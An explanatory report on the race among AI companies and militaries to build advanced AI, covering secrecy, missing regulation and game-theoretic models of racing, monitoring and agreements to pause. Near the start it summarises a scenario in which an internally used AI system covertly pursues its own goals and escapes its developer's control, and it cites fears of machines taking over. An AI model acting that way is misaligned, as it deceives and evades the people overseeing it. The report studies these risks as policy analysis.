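# The race among companies and militaries to build advanced AI, the lack of binding rules, and the secrecy around it

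## What the worry is and where it came from

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work. As of December 2026, a few companies in the United States and China are competing to build it, while governments and their armed forces buy, fund and study the results. Some of the companies also aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The companies largely decide for themselves how much of their work to publish. The worry is that someone in this race will build a dangerous system before anyone knows how to control it, and perhaps before outsiders know it exists.

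*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two ways advanced AI could be dangerous. In the first, a company uses an AI system in its own research without realising that the system is covertly pursuing other goals, and loses control of it. In the second, the system works as intended, and its owners quietly gather so much power that democratic institutions can no longer check them. In 2025, both scenarios were conjectures about systems more capable than any then on the market.

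### From chips to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or state body that trains such models. Training takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which the developer spreads over thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. People in the field call both the chips and the calculations they perform "compute", and often measure it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022.

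Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model starts as a very long list of random numbers called weights. Software feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the real text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the model predicts text well, which has required it to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning.

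As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words into which the software cuts the text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. One H100 chip running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 25 years to do that many, while a thousand would need about nine days.

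Further training turns the text predictor into something people can use. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and adjusts it towards the answers that human raters prefer. The developer also gives the model mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check, and rewards the attempts that succeed. Staff test the model during and after training for ability, reliability, and dangerous skills such as helping with a cyberattack. Sometimes they also invite outside testers.

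A developer's own staff often start using a new AI system well before the public can. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The internal version may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers eventually get. Its most valuable use is in the developer's own laboratory. By 2024, Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI. Automated AI research means using models to do the research and engineering that produces their successors.

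Release is the last step, and a model may never reach it. A company can release a model by offering it through an app, selling access to it over the internet, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. The time between a model's first use inside its developer and its public release is called the deployment lag. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of systems to be used only inside the companies that made them, possibly for as long as they are in use.

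### Who is competing at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the American companies, and Elon Musk's xAI and Meta are spending heavily to catch up. In China the main developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. They trail by some months and publish the weights of many of their models. Governments take part mostly by buying models for their defence ministries and funding research, chips and power supply. A government could also train a frontier model itself, or take over a company that does. Stix and colleagues mention that companies might merge with state projects, and add that most of the concerns they raise would still apply.

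According to the same report, in early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Google DeepMind considered it plausible that AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks would arrive by 2030. These forecasts deserve some skepticism because they come from people who raise money on the prospect of such AI, but they are still good evidence of what the companies are trying to build.

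### The early warnings

The idea is older than any of these firms. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. At the time he thought this would be good, and he opened his paper by writing that human survival depended on building the machine early.

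Good later changed his mind, and the present worry began with his reason for doing so. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiographical note for an award ceremony, but nobody read it aloud there. James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good's former assistant gave him a copy. In the note, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He gave no further argument.

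In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only guarantees that someone else will get there first. He thought progress would continue even if governments were terrified of the outcome. This is the strong version of the case against rules, which holds that they are futile as well as missing. It assumes that rivals cannot make binding agreements with one another.

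Barrat, an American documentary film-maker, brought these concerns to a wide readership in *Our Final Invention* (2013). He wrote in the opening chapter that many organisations in many nations were working on human-level AI "with insufficient safeguards". He named six companies (Cycorp, Google, Novamente, Numenta, Self-Aware Systems and Vicarious) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. He thought that whoever first built a system able to improve itself would win outright, so each nation had a motive to start before its enemies did. He added that 56 countries had battlefield robots or were developing them, and that there was a race to make them autonomous.

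Secrecy is a recurring theme of Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, he discusses Vinge's comparison of superintelligence to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Barrat pictures many researchers working secretly on technology with catastrophic potential, and concludes, "No one will know who is ahead, so everyone will assume someone else is." Allison Berke, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a US Air Force journal, reports that Barrat drew "sinister conclusions" from the secrecy of companies like Google and from DARPA's funding aims. Secrecy and military money are grounds for suspicion, but they are weak evidence of how far anyone had got. Of the six companies on Barrat's list, only Google trains frontier models today, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed in 2013.

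Reviewers had other reservations. Berke thought Barrat and his fellow authors should have looked harder at feared technologies that did not end in disaster, such as nuclear weapons and space travel, where deliberate cooperation and technical limits both helped. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, noted in his Scientific American review of *Our Final Invention* that human-level AI was "essentially never in the news" and that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover. He was less sure than Barrat that AI would transform the world, and said the book spent only about half a chapter on what anyone could do about the risk. But he accepted its account of the economic and military pressures, and thought people could harness them, since nobody gains from the destruction of humanity.

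### Would governments notice?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, treated the matter more systematically a year later in *Superintelligence* (2014). The fifth chapter concerns what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. Whether a project could get one depends on how fast AI improves once it reaches human level. Bostrom wrote the speed as a fraction:

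rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While humans do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort equals its own intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is a constant, k, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence grows exponentially. Nobody has measured k for such a system, and Bostrom offered the equation as an illustration.

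A lead of a few months could matter a great deal. If projects need nine months to get from human level to the point where the system mainly improves itself, and three more to reach superintelligence, a project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the self-improving stage. Leads of that size are common. Bostrom compared six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, and found that the second country trailed the first by anywhere from one month to 60.

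Bostrom expected a government that saw superintelligence coming to nationalise the project developing it, or to steal or destroy the project if it was abroad. In 2014, though, intelligence agencies did not seem to him to be looking very hard. He thought they would start once respected scientists came to believe that superintelligence might be near. Tracking the leading project would then be fairly easy, he thought, because agencies would need to watch only a handful of well-funded projects, but preventing all such work everywhere would be far harder.

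Bostrom expected projects that need a lot of physical equipment, such as whole brain emulation (copying a human brain into software), to be easier to monitor. He thought AI research would be harder to monitor because it needed only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and paper. Capable researchers leave traces in papers, conferences and degrees, so a government could identify most of them. But a project kept secret from the start could be disguised as ordinary software development, and only skilled people reading its code would find out. He could not rule out that a lone programmer would make the last breakthrough, or that intelligence agencies would completely fail to detect a project.

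Bostrom had at least one historical example of an idea kept secret. British government cryptographers knew the principles of public-key encryption, which now protects most internet traffic, in the early 1970s, several years before academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978. Hiding an idea like that doesn't require hiding a large facility. In the same book, Bostrom also said the first human-level AI might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which now looks more likely.

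### What has changed since

When Barrat and Bostrom wrote, no country had a law about advanced AI, though several have since passed laws that touch on it. A small team could also plausibly reach the front of the field. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto had set off the modern boom in neural networks with a model they trained in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of recent years at more than a thousand times the compute of GPT-3. By the arithmetic above, a run of that size would take 100,000 H100s about three months. In 2024 xAI installed that many in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Such a site costs billions of dollars, draws as much electricity as a city, and is known to the people who live nearby.

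Few organisations can pay to build frontier AI models. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which participants act as governments and AI companies. It lists the "enormous compute requirements" of frontier models among the reasons so few actors can steer AI development. Intelligence services have also taken an interest. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the United States has closely watched China's progress in AI for several years, probably since 2015. The article assumes that China watches the American laboratories in return, which is a safe assumption.

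AI companies now disclose less about how they build their models. In its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI gave the model's size and the make-up of its training data. In its GPT-4 technical report three years later, it left out both, citing competition as one reason. Stix and colleagues expect competition to lead companies to hold back models as well as methods. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded from the simulation games they ran that people with only public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is going on. Their view is common, but it is a judgement and not a measurement of the real industry.

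### Three claims

This history gave rise to three claims that people now often make together, all less precise than they sound: that AI is unregulated, that any firm or military could build a powerful system in secret, and that no outsider can tell how close anyone is to building one.

Whether AI is "unregulated" depends on the activity. A legislature can write rules for training a model, using it inside the company that built it, selling it, or putting it in a weapon, and rules for one of these may not cover the others. It also matters whether a rule is legally binding or a company has only promised to follow it.

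Building AI in secret can mean two different things. A well-known company with well-known data centres may have a model it has not announced, which is close to what Barrat suspected of Google. Or an entire project may be hidden, including its chips, staff and electricity supply, like the front organisation Bostrom imagined. Evidence that one is easy does little to show that the other is.

A newspaper reader, an engineer at a rival company and an intelligence service with satellites and informants have different evidence about how close anyone is to building superintelligence. There is also no agreement on what would count as reaching it. An outsider might know to within a few months how one company's models compare with another's and still have no idea how far either company is from superintelligence.

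## Why competing developers cut corners

I. J. Good expected international competition to override caution but gave no argument for it. Economists and game theorists have since developed one. The first developer to build advanced AI collects a large reward, skipping safety work speeds up development, and an accident also hurts people outside the race. Each developer can then have a good reason to hurry, even if all of them would be better off if they all went slowly.

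### A race between two players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which people were paid to play a game based on the argument. Two players run rival companies. In each round, they simultaneously choose between safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves it forward 1.5 steps.

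Each round also brings a small payoff. The players share 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a safe player then loses 1 point for the safety work. Against a safe rival, a player earns 1.0 by being safe and 2.4 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, the player earns 0.6 by being safe and 2.0 by being unsafe. Unsafe development therefore earns 1.4 points more whatever the rival does.

The risk comes in only at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race has nine. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points, or each gets 50 if they tie. A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability of

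maximum risk × (unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds)

The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. At 60%, a winner who played unsafe in three of nine rounds has a 20% chance of losing everything. The loser keeps the small payoffs from each round and runs no risk.

Average earnings in a nine-round race work out as follows:

| Player's strategy | Rival's strategy | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
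|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe once, then safe | Always safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

At a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always play safe earn more than twice as much as two who always play unsafe. But a player can beat a safe rival by playing unsafe for just one round. That puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize with only about a 7% chance of losing it. The safe rival ends up with 8.6 points. The obvious defence is to play unsafe too, and if both players keep doing so, they earn about 27 points each.

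This conflict arises only at intermediate levels of risk. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) analysed an earlier version of the game with a fixed finishing line and a very large prize. Suppose unsafe players move s times as fast as safe ones, and a player who is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback. As a group, the players do better by being safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But if players copy whoever is doing well, safe play spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all the players would prefer a safe race but end up in an unsafe one. Below 33%, the players gain from speed, so a rule that slowed them down would leave them worse off.

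Han and colleagues report that the result also holds when the players share the setback. But they measure welfare by what the players earn, which leaves out any harm to bystanders. That's a big omission for a technology that could hurt millions of people, and it makes the case for leaving a fast race alone look stronger than it is.

### What people and AI models did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited players online and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. The stakes were small, with 100 points worth £2. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%, even though two reckless players could expect to lose almost everything at 90%.

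Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Each player also chose among gambles of increasing risk, and this choice did not predict unsafe play. The 10% condition, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. This modest effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

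The best predictor of unsafe play was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Each step of lead cut the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter, but only when both players had just been safe, and the result was significant (p = 0.048) only when the analysis included each player's first move. Without the first move, p was 0.11. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed. The experiment is decent evidence that people become reckless in response to a reckless rival, but weak evidence that they do so because they are falling behind.

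*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models. For humans it was 56%. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high, while GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed.

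These figures are weak evidence of how cautious the models would be in real work. When Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive, the results for a very cautious executive and one very willing to take risks differed by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested how well a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Qwen was not one of the seven models, so it's unclear how well those seven were following the race.

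### When one accident ruins everyone

In the laboratory game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, but one company's accident with advanced AI could also hurt its rivals and everyone else. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a race with this kind of danger. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

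Each company in the model divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. The company chooses how much goes to capability research, and sticks to that share throughout. The more it chooses, the sooner it arrives and the greater the danger along the way. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet:

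hazard = (danger of having such a capable model + danger from the speed of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with time. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Going slowly means more months with dangerous models, but also more safety knowledge by the time the most dangerous ones arrive. Under most of Gan's assumptions, the second effect is larger.

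Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level. The contest is far from winner-takes-all, but the advantage of a lead strongly affects how long a company is willing to wait.

Suppose that a month's delay by all N companies would cut the total hazard by V. If only one company waits, the hazard falls by V/N. Waiting costs that company r, because its profits arrive later, and κ(N − 1)π/N, because it is less likely to win the prize. Here κ measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The company waits only if V/N is larger than the two costs together. Multiplying by N gives:

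V > N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

With three companies, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side comes to about 8.3% a month. If a common rule made all the companies wait together, nobody's chance of winning would change and the whole of V would count, so another month would be worth waiting for if V were above 0.25%. A racing company therefore needs 33 times as much safety to justify a month's delay. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest arises because each company ignores how its own speed affects the others.

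Gan calculates these outcomes:

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
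| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

More companies make the race faster because each has more rivals to take the prize from and weighs a smaller share of the danger in its decisions. The table holds the total hazard at a given speed constant as companies are added. If each new company adds its own hazard instead, individual companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

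One company's restraint lowers the risk, but by less than a common rule would. In this model of three companies, if one cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Vernor Vinge argued that restraint only hands the lead to somebody else. In the model, the company that holds back does lose the lead, but its restraint still makes everyone safer. If the prize were smaller, the rivals could speed up instead.

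In the model, full openness works as well as the common rule. If every company published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's work would move all of them towards the same danger, so they would choose the slow pace on their own. Gan points out that real companies publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read whatever they published. The model also leaves out deliberate misuse, which publishing powerful methods could make easier. These limitations make the result a poor guide to whether companies should publish everything today.

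Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit the speed of development and each company still gains as much from hurrying. But if the accord led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would use all the rest for capability research.

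### How much to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions in Gan's model. He took them from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The same example supplied the three companies and a 40% probability of catastrophe under strict regulation. Gan used that probability to set how quickly safety research reduces risk. He also assumed that racing companies would spend half of their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the competition to produce that share. The model therefore shows what a common rule would change if the race were this fast and dangerous, but it can't show that the real race is.

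The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the probability of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points when the probability is 75%. The reward for speed also matters less when the danger is lower. Removing it as the first step closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule in the 75% case, but 69% in the 25% case. If Gan instead starts by making each company count all the danger it creates, removing the reward afterwards closes 39% and 20% of the gap. If the danger is below about 12%, companies would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a reward for speed. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%, although they covered a broader question than the risk of a full-speed race.

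Safety knowledge also has to grow with time. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Gan also cannot reproduce the assumed race if the period lasts less than about 13 months. The slow path requires compute to keep doubling every six months for almost six years, an increase of nearly 3,000 times, while the companies do hardly any capability research. They probably would not keep buying chips at that rate if their models barely improved.

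Real companies can also change course when their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose choices depend on how far each has progressed. In the model, evenly matched firms can both pause while their capabilities are only slightly beyond what safety research can handle, and race once they are well past it. If that's right, a voluntary pause is easiest to sustain early.

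Even with these doubts, the basic argument is sound. It needs only a real advantage from arriving early and a danger that each company partly ignores, not a 75% risk or an exact value for the prize. I. J. Good was more pessimistic and thought the competitors could never agree to stop. In Gan's model, all three companies would be better off under a common rule, but each would also gain by breaking it.

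### Customers, courts and reputation

Companies in other industries also gain from being early, but many still make safe products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make them pay for their failures. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who wrote the paper while working at OpenAI, expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

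They also doubted that being first is always a big advantage. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and the race may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. The size of the advantage affects the danger. When Gan halves the value of a head start, the probability of catastrophe in the race falls from 75% to 49%.

Competition can even reward safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that all use the same company's AI system. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. An agency that trains its chatbot to make fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from the others, so each agency tends to spend more on safety than would maximize the agencies' joint profits. But the company that supplies the system may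 spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit of its safety work.

Tsoy's result is theoretical and excludes catastrophic risks, but it is a useful correction to the idea that competition always makes products less safe. It applies best to frequent, visible failures, such as rude or wrong answers, that quickly lose a firm money. For rarer dangers, competition can instead reduce safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less careful one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but the report finds little evidence on how well they work in the long run.

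Customers can punish a company by taking their business elsewhere, but only over products they use. Commercial pressure for safety is therefore weakest when a developer keeps its most capable model for its own research, even though that model may still be helping the developer get ahead of its rivals.

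## What happens when rivals cannot see each other's progress

When a company keeps its best model private, neither its rivals nor its customers know how advanced it is. In one of the earliest mathematical models of an AI race, the race is safest when nobody knows how advanced anyone is. Barrat feared instead that secrecy would make a race worse, because everyone would assume that someone else was ahead. In more recent models, secrecy can make it impossible for rivals to stop. The modelling results are compatible because they concern different information. Secrecy about how advanced a company is can make its rivals less reckless, but they find it harder to slow down if they can't tell whether the company has done so.

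### Knowing how close a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

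A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. Skipping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so recklessness matters less when μ is large, meaning that capabilities differ widely.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out what the teams would choose if they knew no team's capability (not even their own), if each knew only its own, and if all of them knew everyone's.

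Suppose first that nobody knows anything, so all the teams choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of ruining its own success. The expected cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

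s = μ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If each team knows its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risks.

If every team's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must cut its own safety to s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e.

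In one example, two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, μ is 2 and e is 1. If they know nothing, both choose complete safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety of 0.75 and wins with a 25% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader is only 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety of 0.3 and the risk is 70%. But if the second team's capability were only 0.2, the leader would be 1.3 ahead. It could then be completely safe if both capabilities were public, but would still run a 25% risk if each team knew only its own. Knowing a rival's capability raises the risk when the race is close and lowers it when the leader is far ahead.

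The formulas give these average risks of disaster over all possible capabilities:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When μ doubles from 2 to 4, the risk falls much faster with private information than with public. A reckless winner is likely with private information only if both teams are weak, while with public information the teams only need to be close together. Public information is safer in the third row, where enmity and μ are both low, because a second team that doesn't much mind losing has little reason to take a big risk to overtake a leader it can see.

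Total ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, but it is no longer realistic. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers constantly test their own models and can buy access to their rivals' released ones. The last two columns are therefore the realistic ones to compare, and either can be safer.

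The teams also choose their safety once and can't make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues mentioned that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement to the model in which every team promises to give away part of the winnings. If the teams promise half and regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, the effect on their choices is the same as cutting enmity from 1 to 0.625. With public information, this lowers the risk in the first row from 42% to 28%. Bova and colleagues found that teams are often more willing to join once they know everyone's capabilities, so the information that makes the race more dangerous can also make an agreement easier to reach.

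### Why it is hard to stop first

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He replied, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In a joint session with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hassabis said that human-level AI was five to ten years away and that a slightly slower pace might be good. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years, but said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline.

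Amodei's main obstacle to slowing down was China. When the moderator told him that he could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology, and that it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he adds that if the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, only he and Hassabis would be competing, and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

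In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why rivals who all want to slow down find it so hard. They also quote Amodei as saying that a slowdown "would be better for the world". Transformer attributes the line to Amodei too, but the Forum's machine-made transcript attributes it to Hassabis. The discrepancy matters little, since both men said they would like more time.

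In one model, two firms develop AI at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

Imagine that one firm has just stopped. If the other carries on for another month, it raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing them all. It should therefore carry on only while

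proportional gain in profits > hazard

If another month would add 2% to profits, the firm should carry on if that month brings a 1% chance of disaster, but stop if it brings a 3% chance.

When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where this condition fails for two evenly matched firms. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see that it has stopped and want to stop too.

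Perfect visibility limits the race, but the firms may still continue until disaster is likely. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if one unit of time is a year, two tied firms gain from further development at a rate of 0.8 a year. The hazard rate for disaster starts at 0.2 a year and doubles about every 21 months. The firms stop after three and a half years, by which time the cumulative chance of disaster is 78%. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after less than two years, when the cumulative chance would be 44%.

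If a rival takes time to notice that a firm has stopped, the first firm to stop is in a worse position, because its rival keeps taking its customers and creating danger. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in any year of development. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and the firm discounts future profits at 10%.

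A firm then values its future, in years of current profit, at 10 if both firms stop now and 1.18 if both race until disaster. If it stops and its rival never notices, its future is worth 0.74. Stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would notice within 15 years on average, and both firms then eventually stop. If noticing would take longer, two firms that expect each other to race will both do so until disaster. Even when both eventually stop, each would prefer the other to stop first, but the benefit of holding out shrinks the faster firms notice that a rival has stopped.

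Fifteen years is a very easy standard to meet. With these numbers, delayed news does little damage by itself as long as each firm is sure the other will stop once it notices.

### When a rival might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then drop that certainty. Each firm now thinks there is some probability, p, that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, the previous example has three zones:

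- Low trust (p below about 9%): neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- Intermediate trust (p between 9% and 17%): two rational firms may both stop immediately, or they may race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.
- High trust (p above 17%): the chance that two rational firms race for ever has an upper limit, which falls quickly as trust rises. At p = 50%, it is about 4%.

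Such low trust is enough only because the race is so dangerous. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the same formulas give a low-trust boundary of 38% and no intermediate zone. When the danger is smaller, firms gain less from stopping, so they need to trust each other more.

Faster news about a rival can weaken an agreement to stop, though news that is faster still can strengthen it. Suppose two firms agree to stop on the same date, but each thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is rational. Each is tempted to continue past the date until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the other is rational and news takes three years to arrive, waiting for proof is worth 4.6 years of profit, compared with 10 for stopping on time. If news takes one year, waiting is worth 6.9, so a firm gives up less profit by breaking the agreement.

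Stopping without an agreement works differently, because the first firm needs its rival to notice and follow. Faster news always makes this more attractive. At 8% trust, the expected gains, in years of current profit, are:

| Average time to notice a stop | Keeping to the agreed date instead of waiting for proof | Stopping first instead of racing on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | +0.04 | −0.28 |
| 1 year | −0.14 | −0.11 |
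| 6 months | −0.24 | +0.02 |

The firms can keep their agreement if the delay is longer than about 28 months. If it is between about 7 and 28 months, they can't keep the agreement and neither will stop first, so they race until disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile when the delay is shorter than about 7 months, but at six months the chance that two rational firms never stop could still be as high as 90%. A large improvement in monitoring would be more useful than a small one.

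A rational rival might never stop developing AI because it thinks the danger is small. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

In the role-playing games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, players found it hard to trust one another and often deceived one another, even when they had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most frequent events. This evidence comes from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and players with nothing at stake may lie more readily than real executives. But it suggests that signing an agreement would not remove the doubts Fudenberg and Koh describe.

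### Models that rivals see late

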